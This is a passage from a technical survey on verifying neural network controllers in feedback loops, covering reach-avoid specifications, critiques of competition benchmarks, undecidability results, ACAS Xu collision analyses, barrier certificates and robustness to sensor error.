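Every trajectory enters the goal, but there is no step at which all the carts are in it. The reachable sets at steps 1 to 4 are [1, 2], [0.5, 1.5], [0.25, 1] and [0.125, 0.5], and none of them lies inside the goal. Later sets are even closer to 0, so a longer horizon would not change this.

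Requiring each start to reach the goal at some step is thus different from requiring all starts to be in the goal at the same step. The literature uses both requirements, along with a third that fixes the step in advance. Everett and colleagues count a reach-avoid property as verified if the whole reachable set is in the goal at the final step and touches no avoid set at any step. Akinwande and colleagues give each start its own arrival step. The table compares the three requirements for the cart, with a horizon of 4 steps.

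| Goal set | Own step for each start | One common step | All inside at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.75, 1.25] | holds | fails | fails |
| [0.2, 1.1] | holds | holds, at step 3 | fails |
| [0, 0.5] | holds | holds, at step 4 | holds |

The final-step condition is the easiest to check, since it needs only one comparison of sets. It suits a task such as parking, where the plant should be in the goal when the run ends, but it is stricter than necessary for a task such as passing a checkpoint. To prove the weaker condition, a tool generally has to split the initial set as in the list above, because the reachable set of all the starts together does not show when each cart arrived.

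It is always acceptable to prove a stricter condition than the one specified. The unicycle only has to reach the target set within 10 s, but simulations showed that it gets there at the last moment, so JuliaReach proved that every trajectory is inside the set at exactly 10 s.

*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these orders. Its forward reach property lets each initial state reach the goal at a different step. Its backward version works back from the goal, computing which states lead into it after one step, two steps and so on, and requires one of these sets to contain the whole initial set. For the cart and the goal [0.75, 1.25], the backward sets are [1.25, 1.75], [1.75, 2.25] and [2.25, 2.75]. Their union covers the initial set [1.5, 2.5], but no single set does, so the backward property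 fails even though the forward one holds.

Their backward avoid property has a more serious problem when there are disturbances. They define the predecessors of a set as the states from which every disturbance leads into it. For an unsafe set, these are only the states from which a collision is certain, but an avoid property needs all the states from which at least one disturbance leads into A. Suppose the cart is at 0 and a push moves it by up to 0.3 in either direction before the next reading. Only some pushes take it past the wall at −0.25, so 0 is not a predecessor of the unsafe set under their definition, and the printed condition accepts it as a safe start for one step. The optimisation problem they give for computing the sets is based on the correct condition, so the error is only in the definition.

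Disturbances add another choice of order to the reach property. The condition of Akinwande and colleagues allows a different step for each start, but the plant must be in the goal at that step under every disturbance. Suppose a headwind slows the cart, so that at full speed it covers between 0.3 and 0.5 per step. From position 2 it can be anywhere in [1.5, 1.7] after one step, [1, 1.4] after two and [0.5, 1.1] after three. Every trajectory enters the goal, [0.75, 1.25], because the goal is 0.5 wide and the cart moves at most 0.5 per step. But at step 2 a slow cart has not yet arrived, and by step 3 a fast one may have left. This loop fails the condition even though every trajectory reaches the goal. The condition is still safe to use, because any loop that meets it has the reach property.

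### Adaptive cruise control as a complete specification

The dynamics in the cruise-control benchmark of Sasaki and colleagues are simple enough to check by hand. Distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second.

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| State | Position x, speed v and acceleration a of both cars |
| Plant, for each car | dx/dt = v, dv/dt = a, da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001 v², where c is the commanded acceleration |
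| Lead car | Brakes throughout, with c = −2 |
| Controller | Sets c for the following car every 0.1 s |
| Initial set, lead car | Position 90 to 110, speed 32 to 32.2, acceleration 0 |
| Initial set, following car | Position 10 to 11, speed 30 to 30.2, acceleration 0 |
| Disturbances | None |
| Horizon | 5 s |
| Requirement | For every permitted trajectory and every t in [0, 5], x_lead − x_own ≥ 10 + 1.4 v_own |

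The requirement must hold at time 0, since otherwise no controller could meet it. The smallest initial gap is 90 − 11 = 79 m and the largest initial safe distance is 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28 m, so the requirement holds at time 0 with almost 27 m to spare.

The question in the accompanying text is whether a collision occurs within 5 s, but the formula is much stricter. Proving the formula therefore rules out such a collision, but a counterexample might only show a car following at 50 m.

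The requirement is also easy to meet. A controller that always commands zero acceleration would pass. Ignoring air drag, which slows both cars almost equally, the smallest possible gap after the first second or two is about 78.5 + 2.8t − t². At 5 s this is 67.5 m, still 15 m more than required. The gap falls below the safe distance just before 7 s, and the cars collide shortly after 10 s. All four tools in the competition verified the benchmark's network, but this does not show that the network brakes when it should. A horizon of 7 s would have tested that. The requirement also covers only one, fairly gentle, way for the lead car to brake.

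Any avoid property is worth testing with a controller that does nothing, because a plant that starts out safe often stays safe for a while without control.

### Reading other specifications critically

The TORA benchmark is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside. The network turns the arm to bring the cart to rest at position 0. Two of the benchmark's three controllers must bring the cart, within 5 s, to a position between −0.1 and 0.2 and a velocity between −0.9 and −0.6. This goal constrains only two of the four state variables, so the arm may be at any angle and turning at any speed. Although the network is meant to stop the cart, the goal excludes a cart at rest. A cart inside the goal is moving at 0.6 or faster through a region 0.3 wide, so it leaves within half a second. Even if the network never applies any torque, a cart that starts in the middle of the initial set swings through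 a corner of the goal after about 4.87 s, although this isn't true of every permitted start. Verifying that a controller reaches this goal therefore shows that the cart passes through a certain region at a certain speed, but gives little information on whether the controller can stop it.

The quadrotor's controller must bring x₃ into [0.94, 1.06] and "remain within these bounds", with a horizon of 5 s. The text calls x₃ the attitude, but it is the altitude. It starts between −0.4 and 0.4, outside these bounds, and the specification doesn't say when it must enter them. A trajectory that enters at the last instant therefore qualifies, so the requirement means only that x₃ must be within the bounds at 5 s. The cart-pole benchmark avoids this problem by including a settling time. The cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero from 8 s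 to 10 s. The quadrotor's requirement also doesn't constrain the other eleven state variables, so a vehicle that drifts sideways at the right altitude meets it.

The docking property requires the spacecraft's speed to stay at or below 0.2 plus 2n times its distance from the target for 40 s, where n = 0.001027. This is purely an avoid property, so a spacecraft that never docks can satisfy it. However, an unpowered spacecraft that starts at the nearest corner of the initial set and heads for the target at the highest permitted initial speed breaks the limit after about 11 s.

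Sasaki and colleagues blame the curved boundary of the safe set for the benchmark remaining unsolved. An engineer can replace this set with a smaller one that has flat sides. With s_x and s_y for the position and v_x and v_y for the velocity, it is enough that

|v_x| ≤ 0.1414 + n (s_x + s_y) and |v_y| ≤ 0.1414 + n (s_x + s_y)

The speed is at most √2 times the larger of |v_x| and |v_y|, and the distance is at least (s_x + s_y)/√2, so these conditions imply the original limit. They are four linear inequalities, and the whole initial set satisfies them. At the nearest corner of the initial set, they allow up to 0.285 m/s in each direction, and the initial velocities go up to 0.28 m/s. Proving that the system stays within the smaller set defined by these inequalities would be enough to verify the benchmark, but a failed proof would be inconclusive because the system may leave that set while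 still obeying the original limit.

**Attitude control.** The text requires that the system "should not reach" an unsafe set within 3 s, but then contradicts this by saying that the aim is to show that the specification does not hold. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified that the system avoids the set, so the second statement is presumably a leftover or a slip. The unsafe set is a small box that limits all six state variables, and a state is unsafe only if it is within all six limits at once. A plot of one variable against time can therefore cross the unsafe band without any violation.

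### Languages for timed requirements

The competition still distributes its specifications as plain text, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard format like VNN-LIB that would state the initial set and the kind of property. Signal temporal logic, an existing language for the timed part of a specification, combines conditions on the state with operators that apply over a time window. The operator □[a, b] means "at every time from a to b", and ◇[a, b] means "at some time from a to b".

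- Cruise control: □[0, 5] (x_lead − x_own ≥ 10 + 1.4 v_own)
- TORA: ◇[0, 5] (−0.1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.2 and −0.9 ≤ x₂ ≤ −0.6)
- Single pendulum: □[0.5, 1] (0 ≤ θ ≤ 1)

Operators can be nested. For the quadrotor, ◇[0, 4] □[0, 1] (0.94 ≤ x₃ ≤ 1.06) requires the altitude to stay in the band for at least 1 s, starting at some time in the first 4 s. The formula removes the ambiguity in the original wording.

A formula is true or false of a single trajectory, and the specification adds that every permitted trajectory must satisfy it. ◇ therefore lets each trajectory arrive at its own time. A formula can require all trajectories to arrive at the same step only if the engineer names that step. In the usual quantitative version, a formula also has a margin. For □[0, 2] (x > −0.25), the margin is the smallest value of x + 0.25 along the trajectory. For a cart that starts at 1.5, the margin is 0.375, its distance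 from the wall after 2 s. Several methods check such formulas with reachable sets, and *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites work of this kind on linear and hybrid systems.

In the logic of Akintunde and colleagues, each formula specifies the number of steps and whether the property must hold on every trajectory or only on some trajectory. AXᵏ means "on all trajectories, at step k", EXᵏ means "on at least one trajectory, at step k", and AGᵏ means "on all trajectories, at every step from 1 to k". On VerticalCAS, they checked separately for each step from 1 to 6 whether the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically, for every choice the pilot can make. With an initial climb rate of −28.5 ft/s, the property holds at steps 1 and 6 but fails at steps 2 to 5. If the pilot accelerates as slowly as permitted and the network keeps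 advising a climb, the distances at the six steps are about 105, 88, 80, 79, 87 and 103 feet. Someone who mistook AX⁶ for AG⁶ would therefore miss the violations at steps 2 to 5.

For the slowest descent, −19.5 ft/s, the property held at all six steps for all 729 sequences of the pilot's choices. These are the first six of the ten steps in the competition benchmark, where the tools tested only fixed strategies for the pilot.

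### Requirements without a time limit

"The cart never hits the wall" and "the pendulum eventually becomes upright" are properties with no horizon. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that reachability without a horizon is undecidable for loops that run in discrete steps, with a ReLU network as the controller and polyhedra (regions bounded by linear inequalities) as the initial and target sets. This means that no algorithm can determine in finite time, for every such loop, whether some initial state leads into the target after any number of steps.

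The proof shows that a loop can run a computer program. A two-counter machine is a very simple computer with two counters that hold non-negative whole numbers. Its program is a numbered list of instructions, which can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it (unless it is already 0), jump to another line if a counter is 0, or stop. Even so, no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever stops.

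The current line and the two counters describe the machine at any moment. The network takes these three numbers as input and outputs the values they will have after the next instruction. The plant only copies the network's output into the new state, so each step of the loop executes one instruction.

To do this, the network has to detect which line is current. For line number ℓ, it can compute

p = ReLU(line − ℓ + 1)

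a = ReLU(p − 2 ReLU(p − 1))

For whole numbers, a is 1 on line ℓ and 0 on every other line. If the instruction on line ℓ adds 1 to the first counter, the network adds a to that counter and to the line number. For subtraction, the new counter is ReLU(counter − a), which never falls below 0. For a jump, ReLU(a − counter) is 1 only if line ℓ is current and the counter is 0, and the network uses this value to change the line number. The parts for all the lines run in parallel, and those for inactive lines change nothing.

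The initial set contains only the state (0, 0, 0), and the target set contains every state whose line number is that of the stop instruction. The loop reaches the target if and only if the machine stops, so an algorithm that could answer every reachability question could also decide whether any given two-counter machine stops.

Suppose a program adds 1 to the first counter on line 0, jumps back to line 0 from line 1 if the second counter is 0, and stops on line 2. The loop's states, written as (line, first counter, second counter), are (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and so on. A person can see that the loop never reaches line 2, because the second counter stays at 0, but a tool that only simulates the loop cannot prove this, however long it runs.

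The networks in the proof are small, with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. One hidden layer is enough if the number of inputs and outputs may grow with the program. With a single initial state and no disturbance, there is only one trajectory, so "some trajectory reaches the target" means the same as "every trajectory reaches the target". The result therefore applies whether the target is a goal to reach or an unsafe set to avoid. Akintunde and colleagues had already proved undecidability for "on all trajectories, eventually", using a loop that simulates a Turing machine and stores its tape in two real numbers.

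Both constructions need numbers with unlimited digits, which no sensor or computer provides. The theorem is about the mathematical model and does not imply that any particular controller is impossible to verify. The cart never hits the wall because [0, 2.5] is an invariant, a set that the loop cannot leave.

#### What an algorithm can still do

For some plants the question is semi-decidable, meaning that a procedure will eventually answer "yes" if the target is reachable but may run forever if it is not. The procedure checks whether some initial state leads to the target after 0 steps, then 1, then 2, and stops at the first "yes". If the target is an unsafe set, the procedure will eventually find a violation if one exists, but it can never confirm that there is none.

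With one initial state, each of these questions can be answered by simulating the system in exact arithmetic. With a set of initial states, the plant must be simple enough that the tool can compute every state the plant can reach in one step. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that this works for plants that can be described by a Büchi automaton, which here is a finite-state machine that reads numbers digit by digit. This class includes plants that switch between finitely many modes, each with a linear step formula. Schilling and Zimmermann mention a cruise-control model as an example, but the competition's cruise-control benchmark does not have this form because its air drag depends on the square of the speed.

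*Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure that can also return "no". It collects all the states that the loop can reach in up to n steps and stops when another step adds nothing new. It may never stop, even for a harmless loop. The cart's lowest reachable position is 0.125 after four steps and halves with each further step, so the collection keeps growing. The slightly larger set [0, 2.5] certifies the "no" at once, but Akinwande, Katz and colleagues note that such certificates are often difficult to construct. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, also supports requirements with no time limit, written in linear temporal logic, for controllers that may have memory.

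#### Why a fixed horizon is different

The undecidability result does not apply to a fixed horizon of n steps if the plant is piecewise linear. Akintunde and colleagues showed in 2018 how to combine n copies of the network and the plant into one mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit has one variable per step that is 0 or 1, depending on whether the unit is on. The program has a solution exactly if some starting state leads to the target at step n. For four steps, the cart needs eight such variables, which give at most 256 cases, each an ordinary linear program. It is also easy to find out whether the two-counter machine stops within a fixed number of steps, such as 1000.

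They classify the n-step question as NP-complete, like the question for the network alone. Their proof reuses both arguments from Katz and colleagues that Sälzer and Lange later found incomplete. The 2020 paper closes one of the gaps by using the fact that a mixed-integer program with a solution always has one that can be written with reasonably few digits.

A decidable query can still take a long time to answer. In the 2018 experiments, a network had to bring a pendulum close to upright. One typical query took 0.06 s for one step, 1.7 s for four and 150 s for eight, and eight steps cover only 0.4 s of the pendulum's motion. The pendulum's equation also contains a sine, so it is not piecewise linear. Akintunde and colleagues replaced the sine with a trained ReLU network, so their exact answers apply to an approximation of the plant. They point out that the approximation's error matters more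 as the number of steps increases.

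## When a property of the network is enough to make the loop safe

Checking the network alone is cheaper than checking the loop, because the tool analyses a single evaluation and needs no model of the plant. For the same reason, a proved property of the network does not by itself make the loop safe. Take this requirement for the cart again:

x ∈ [1, 2.5] ⇒ u ∈ [−1, −0.5]

The controller N satisfies the property regardless of the plant it controls. With a control period of 0.5 s, the cart never reaches the wall at −0.25. With the same network and proof but a control period of 3 s, a cart that starts at 1.5 moves left at full speed until the next reading, which takes it to −1.5, far inside the unsafe set.

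The requirement also does not cover positions below 1. A controller that always outputs −1 meets the requirement, but even with a control period of 0.5 s, it moves the cart from 1.5 to 1, 0.5, 0 and then into the wall.

### ACAS Xu in the closed loop

The same gap exists for ACAS Xu. None of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked requires the two aircraft to stay apart, because separation also depends on how the aircraft move. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks and the aircraft together in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

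Their assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory exactly and at once. Bak and Tran argue that a real system must cope with much more, but should at least be safe under these conditions. The ownship flies at 100 to 1200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1200. Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the networks' range. It counts as a collision if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally when they lose vertical separation.

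The search runs backwards from the collisions:

1. Round the state to a grid before it enters the network. The first grid has steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, so the tool can simply run it on each one.
2. Divide all collision states into cells, 1,267,200 of them for the first grid.
3. For each cell, compute exactly which states lead into it one second later, and keep those for which the network gives the advisory that leads there.
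4. Repeat this until no states are left, which makes the cell safe, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. In the second case, the tool has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.
5. Replay that encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft no longer collide, refine the grid and search again.

This usually produced a collision with the original networks in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four in detail.

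| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1113 | The ownship turns right as soon as the intruder is in range, but they are 309 feet apart after 58 s |
| 114 | 1100 | The ownship has cleared the intruder's path, but the advisories turn it back, and they are 254 feet apart after 61 s |
| 964 | 1198 | The ownship turns right until the end, and they are 498.5 feet apart when they lose vertical separation |
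| 111 | 390 | The advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision |

In the first encounter, the network advised a turn at every reading from 59,661 feet onwards, so it complied throughout with any rule against advising "clear of conflict". In the second, the starting positions and speeds imply that the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if both had flown straight, so the system caused the collision. In the fourth, the switch came just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. The two angles represent the same direction but are very different inputs, and Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause.

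Random tests rarely find such cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000. With the aircraft converging vertically, the average was 0.07. In all 300 million simulations, no collision involved an ownship faster than 453 feet per second, so the simulations missed cases like the third. The paper reports average speeds in the simulated collisions of 133 feet per second for the ownship and 998 for the intruder, which contradict its sentence attributing the collisions to fast ownships and slow intruders.

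Bak and Tran proved safety for ownships flying at 1000 to 1200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cells. It applies only to the system with rounding, so an engineer relying on it has to deploy the rounding step along with the networks. It also establishes safety only at the times of the readings, which are one second apart.

Clavière and colleagues worked forwards from the moment the ownship detects the intruder. They divided the circle of starting positions into 629 arcs and the headings into 316 ranges, which gives 198,764 cells. For each cell, they over-approximated the aircraft's movements and the possible advisories, second by second. If the proof failed for a cell, they split it into eight parts, then split each part that failed into eight again.

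| | Clavière and colleagues | Bak and Tran |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Forwards from first detection | Backwards from collisions |
| Speeds (ft/s) | Ownship 700, intruder 600 | Ownship 100–1200, intruder 0–1200 |
| Starting distance | 8000 ft | More than 60,760 ft |
| Collision check | At every moment | Once a second |
| Delay before an advisory takes effect | 1 s | None |
| Running time | About 12 days | Under a minute for most counterexamples |
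| Result | 90.3% of starts proved safe | Collisions with the original networks |

The other 9.7% of starts are undecided. The algorithm counts a start as proved only if the encounter ends within the 20 s horizon, so some of these starts may lead to encounters that last longer. It proved about 75% of starts with the intruder approaching from ahead on the left or right, and 85% to 100% elsewhere. Clavière and colleagues suggest switching to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in an unproved cell. The two studies do not conflict, because none of the four collisions involves the speeds that Clavière and colleagues fixed.

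### Letting the permitted outputs depend on the state

Clavière and colleagues analysed the whole loop because they think engineers usually can't translate a requirement on the system into a requirement on the network. The network's intended behaviour typically exists only as a set of training examples. For some plants, though, engineers can make this translation.

For the cart with a control period of 0.5 s, the next position is x + 0.5u. It has to be greater than −0.25, so

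x + 0.5u > −0.25, or u > −0.5 − 2x

The network must meet this condition for every x > −0.25. The set of permitted outputs now depends on the state. At x = 2 the condition allows any velocity above −4.5, which doesn't restrict this controller, but at x = 0 it allows only velocities above −0.5.

N meets the condition:

- For x ≥ 1, the output is −1, and −1 > −0.5 − 2x holds whenever x > 0.25.
- For −0.25 < x < 1, the output is −x, and −x > −0.5 − 2x holds whenever x > −0.5.

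Safety then follows by induction. The cart starts to the right of −0.25, and the condition ensures that if it is there at one reading, it is still there at the next. Between readings it moves at constant velocity, so it stays between those two positions. It therefore never reaches the wall, and proving this doesn't require computing a reachable set or choosing a time horizon.

A fixed output set would prevent the cart from ever approaching its target from the right. Close to the wall, the condition permits almost no movement to the left, so a single set for all positions would have to exclude every negative velocity.

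The condition also depends on the plant and the timing. For a control period of T seconds it becomes u > −(x + 0.25)/T, which N meets for every T below 1.25. With a period of 3 s, N fails the condition at x = 1.5, where the velocity must be above −0.58 and N outputs −1. If a push of up to 0.25 can act on the cart, the condition for a 0.5 s period tightens to u > −0.25 − 2x. N still meets it, but with no margin near the wall, which agrees with the largest safe push found earlier.

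A network verifier can check the original condition directly. The query for a counterexample has two linear constraints, x > −0.25 and u ≤ −0.5 − 2x.

### Invariants and barrier certificates

The set x > −0.25 is an invariant of the loop, which means that the state cannot leave the set once it is inside. An invariant proves safety if it contains every initial state and no unsafe state. To show that a set is invariant, it is enough to check that no state in the set can leave it within one control period. This check replaces the long chain of steps that a reachability tool has to follow from the initial set.

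The cart can stop instantly, so the set of all its safe positions is an invariant. Most plants cannot respond instantly. A car 1 m behind another and closing at 30 m/s has not crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The invariant has to exclude such states, so it is usually smaller than the set of currently safe states.

A barrier certificate describes an invariant with a function B that meets three conditions:

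- B is positive at every initial state.
- B is zero or negative at every unsafe state.
- If B is positive at one reading, it stays positive up to and including the next.

For the cart, B(x) = x + 0.25 works, and the third condition is again u > −0.5 − 2x. With continuous feedback, it is enough that B increases wherever it equals zero. For the cart, this means the velocity at −0.25 must be positive, and N outputs 0.25 there. Some authors reverse the signs, so that B is negative on the safe side.

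For complicated plants, researchers train a second network to serve as B. Training doesn't guarantee that the three conditions hold everywhere, so a tool has to verify them. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most such methods need a full model of the plant and rely on SMT solvers, which are general-purpose tools for logical formulas with arithmetic. The solvers' running time can grow exponentially, so they scale poorly to deep networks.

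Recent work uses network verifiers instead. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), Li, Zhong and colleagues combine the controller, the plant and the certificate into one function F and use α,β-CROWN to prove that F is positive on a box of states. The tool bounds F and splits the box as it would for a network alone, processing tens of thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. For the cart, F(x) = x + 0.5 N(x) + 0.25. Its smallest value on [−0.25, 2.5] is 0.125, so the proof has a clear margin. Li and colleagues also describe how to train a controller and its certificate together so that verification is more likely to succeed.

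*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies the same kind of bounds to control barrier functions. These functions require only that every state on the safe side has some action that keeps the plant there, so they are not tied to one controller.

### From a proof about the plant to a query about the network

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) generalizes the argument about the cart into a method called VerSAILLE. The method uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proofs about systems that combine program steps with differential equations.

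1. An engineer writes a control envelope, which gives all the permitted actions for each state instead of choosing one.
2. With the theorem prover KeYmaera X and an invariant, the engineer proves that the plant stays safe forever under any controller that keeps to the envelope.
3. An existing technique called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a formula that relates the state to the chosen action.
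4. A network verifier searches the invariant for a state in which the network's action violates the formula. If there is none, the loop with the network is safe for an unlimited time.

The network enters only in the last step, so after retraining it the engineer repeats only that step.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate the method with a car whose controller sets its velocity directly and must keep its position p positive. The controller acts at least every T seconds. The query that results is

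p > 0 ⇒ p + T N(p) > 0

Setting p = x + 0.25 and T = 0.5 gives the cart's condition. The proof also covers irregular timing, because the controller may act sooner than T.

Cruise control shows how the condition becomes nonlinear. In the version of Teuber and colleagues, the car ahead keeps a constant speed. Let p be the gap and v its rate of change, which is negative when the cars are getting closer. The network chooses the rate a at which v changes, from −100 to 100, where 100 is full braking by the following car. The invariant requires p > 0 and p ≥ v²/200, which means that full braking can still prevent a crash. After one control period of T = 0.1 this must still be true, so the network's output has to satisfy

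p + vT + aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/200

A second condition rules out a crash within the period. If the gap is 5 and v is −25, the state is inside the invariant, which requires a gap of at least 3.125. With a = 0, the gap would shrink to 2.5 by the next reading, but the required gap would still be 3.125. To satisfy the inequality, the network must output an a above about 21.6.

Standard network verifiers cannot check this condition, because they accept only linear constraints and this one contains a². Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, an algorithm that encloses each curved boundary with linear pieces on either side and sends the resulting linear queries to an existing verifier. If the verifier finds a possible counterexample, Mosaic identifies the surrounding region where the same ReLU units are on, which makes the network a single linear formula. An SMT solver then checks the original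 nonlinear condition on that region, so the answer is exact for ReLU networks and polynomial conditions. For one of the aircraft networks described below, simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic needed about 19,000.

### Results for cars, aircraft and an airship

One of the cruise-control networks, with four layers of 64 ReLU units, was unsafe. About 3% of its inputs led to unsafe actions, and simulations from some of those regions ended in crashes. Teuber and colleagues retrained it, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions with counterexamples. After two rounds, the network was safe except at gaps of up to 0.08 with v between −2 and 0.1, where an emergency brake can take over. Verifying it took 124 seconds. The proof covers runs of any length, but only if the gap stays below 100 and v stays between −200 and 200.

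For comparison, NNV, a closed-loop tool from the 2022 ARCH competition, took 711 seconds to prove that the loop is safe for 0.1 seconds from 0.009% of these states. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR, from the same competition, reached no verdict on the same states. Newer versions may do better, and the comparison puts these tools at a disadvantage because they are designed for short horizons and small initial sets.

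The largest case study was VerticalCAS, with 270 ReLU units in each network. Teuber and colleagues reused a control envelope and invariant that other researchers had already proved for aircraft. They analysed an intruder in level flight and left out "clear of conflict" advisories. Of the eight networks, only the two used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six had between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. In one example, the system tells the pilot to climb and then to descend, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. A partial analysis of intruders that climb or descend also found counterexamples for the two networks that were safe against intruders in level flight.

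The third case was an airship avoiding obstacles in turbulent wind. The trained controller never crashed in 30,000 simulated steps, but verification found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The danger came from particular sequences of gusts that almost never occur when gusts are random.

Prebet and colleagues later applied the method to a car in a single highway lane, with a reaction time and braking power that may vary during the drive. They found many counterexamples in two networks trained in a simulator. They attribute these partly to differences between the simulator and the written specification, so the networks had trained on a somewhat different plant from the one in the proof.

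### The cost of this route

Someone has to find the invariant, which can be the hardest part of the work for a new plant. For the cart it takes one line of algebra, and the control literature already contains invariants for braking cars and some aircraft manoeuvres. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) describes a way to reduce the effort by computing the invariant and the envelope numerically, then using differential dynamic logic only to prove that they are correct.

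A nonlinear condition adds to the cost, but a nonlinear plant does not always lead to one. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, studied a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. In their model, the concentration from a single dose rises to a peak and then falls, and the peak is proportional to the dose. Let c be the current concentration, C the safe limit and K the peak caused by one unit of the drug in a given patient. The network's dose N(c) must then satisfy

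c + K N(c) ≤ C

This condition is linear in the dose. It is sufficient for safety as long as each dose has peaked before the next one is given, because the drug already in the blood can then only decline while the new dose adds at most its own peak. Sirman and colleagues prove this argument in the proof assistant Rocq and use the network verifier Marabou only to check the linear condition.

Sirman and colleagues' treatment of the other inputs is less convincing. The network also receives the patient's temperature and white blood cell count, which change during treatment. They fix both at their initial values, on the grounds that the condition involves only the concentration. But the dose depends on all the inputs, so the condition has to hold for every temperature and cell count that the network may receive.

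The condition can also be stricter than necessary, because it applies to every state in the invariant, including states that the loop never reaches. Suppose the cart's controller output −1 for positions between −0.2 and −0.1. The controller would fail the condition, but a cart that starts in [1.5, 2.5] never reaches those positions and stays safe. Such unreached states may also explain why six VerticalCAS networks failed although Julian and Kochenderfer had proved that the system prevents collisions under their assumptions. A smaller invariant sometimes solves the problem. For the cart, [0, 2.5] excludes the positions where the controller fails.

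If the network still fails, the engineer can check the condition while the system runs. Prebet and colleagues describe a monitor that checks each action against the formula and replaces any that violates it with one from a fallback controller. For the cart, the fallback can be to stop, since u = 0 meets the condition at every position to the right of the wall. The method requires a fallback that is safe in every state of the invariant, and some systems, such as aircraft, may not have one.

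## Specifying inputs when the network sees measurements or images

The cart's network has so far received the exact position. A real controller receives a measurement, which also depends on things other than the state, such as sensor noise or the light in which a camera takes a picture. A measurement map h describes this:

y = h(x, e), u = N(y)

Here y is the network's input, and e is the sensor's error or the variation in the scene. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines the loop this way and treats exact knowledge of the state as the special case h(x, e) = x.

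The specification then needs a set of permitted values for e and, as with a disturbance, a statement of whether e stays fixed during a run or may change at every reading. A proof that allows e to change also covers fixed values, but the reverse is not true.

### Bounded sensor error

Suppose the cart's sensor is off by at most 0.1, so that y = x + e with |e| ≤ 0.1. Near the target the controller outputs −y, and the step formula becomes

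x(k+1) = x + 0.5(−x − e) = 0.5x − 0.5e

A single sensor error changes the next position by at most 0.05. Each later step halves the accumulated shift and adds at most 0.05, so the total can reach 0.075, then 0.0875, and so on, but never exceeds 0.1. The error has no effect while the position and the reading are both above 1, because the output is −1 either way. After four steps from [1.5, 2.5], the cart is in [0.05, 0.55], compared with [0.125, 0.5] for a perfect sensor.

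Fixing e does not change whether the cart can hit the wall, because the worst case is a constant error of +0.1. But it does affect whether the cart comes to rest. With a constant error, the cart settles within 0.1 of its target, but if the error alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, the cart can keep moving back and forth by about 0.07 per step.

A requirement on the network alone has to allow for the error too. If the controller must output between −1 and −0.5 at every true position in [1, 2.5], the network must do so for every reading in [0.9, 2.6]. N still passes, since N(0.9) = −0.9. The state-dependent condition from the previous section needs more care, because the limit depends on the true position while the network receives the reading. The query must therefore contain both variables:

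N(x + e) > −0.5 − 2x for every x > −0.25 and every permitted e

N meets this condition for errors up to 0.25, so the cart stays safe indefinitely, even if the error changes at every reading.

This limit equals the limit for a push on the cart only because this controller's output changes no faster than its input. With the steep controller J from the robustness section, a sensor error of 0.01 can halve the speed. Local robustness helps here because it limits how much a measurement error can change the action.

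### Adversarial perturbation inside the loop

A property that must hold for every e in the set already covers slight tampering with the readings. Research on this problem began with the choice of a single action. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) starts from a trained network that predicts the value of each action, meaning the total reward to expect after taking it. Such a controller normally picks the action with the highest value at the observed state. The paper's algorithm assumes that the true state may be anywhere within ε of the observed one, computes a guaranteed lower bound on each action's value over that set, and picks the action with the highest lower bound. Each input can have its own ε, since inputs such as position and joint torque have different scales.

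In a test on balancing a pole on a cart, the score was the number of steps the pole stayed up, to a maximum of 200. The ordinary controller scored 200 with exact readings and 105 when an attack shifted each state variable by up to 0.075. With the defence set to ε = 0.1, the score under attack returned to 200. Much larger values of ε made the controller too cautious. In a pedestrian-avoidance task with ε = 2, the agent ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

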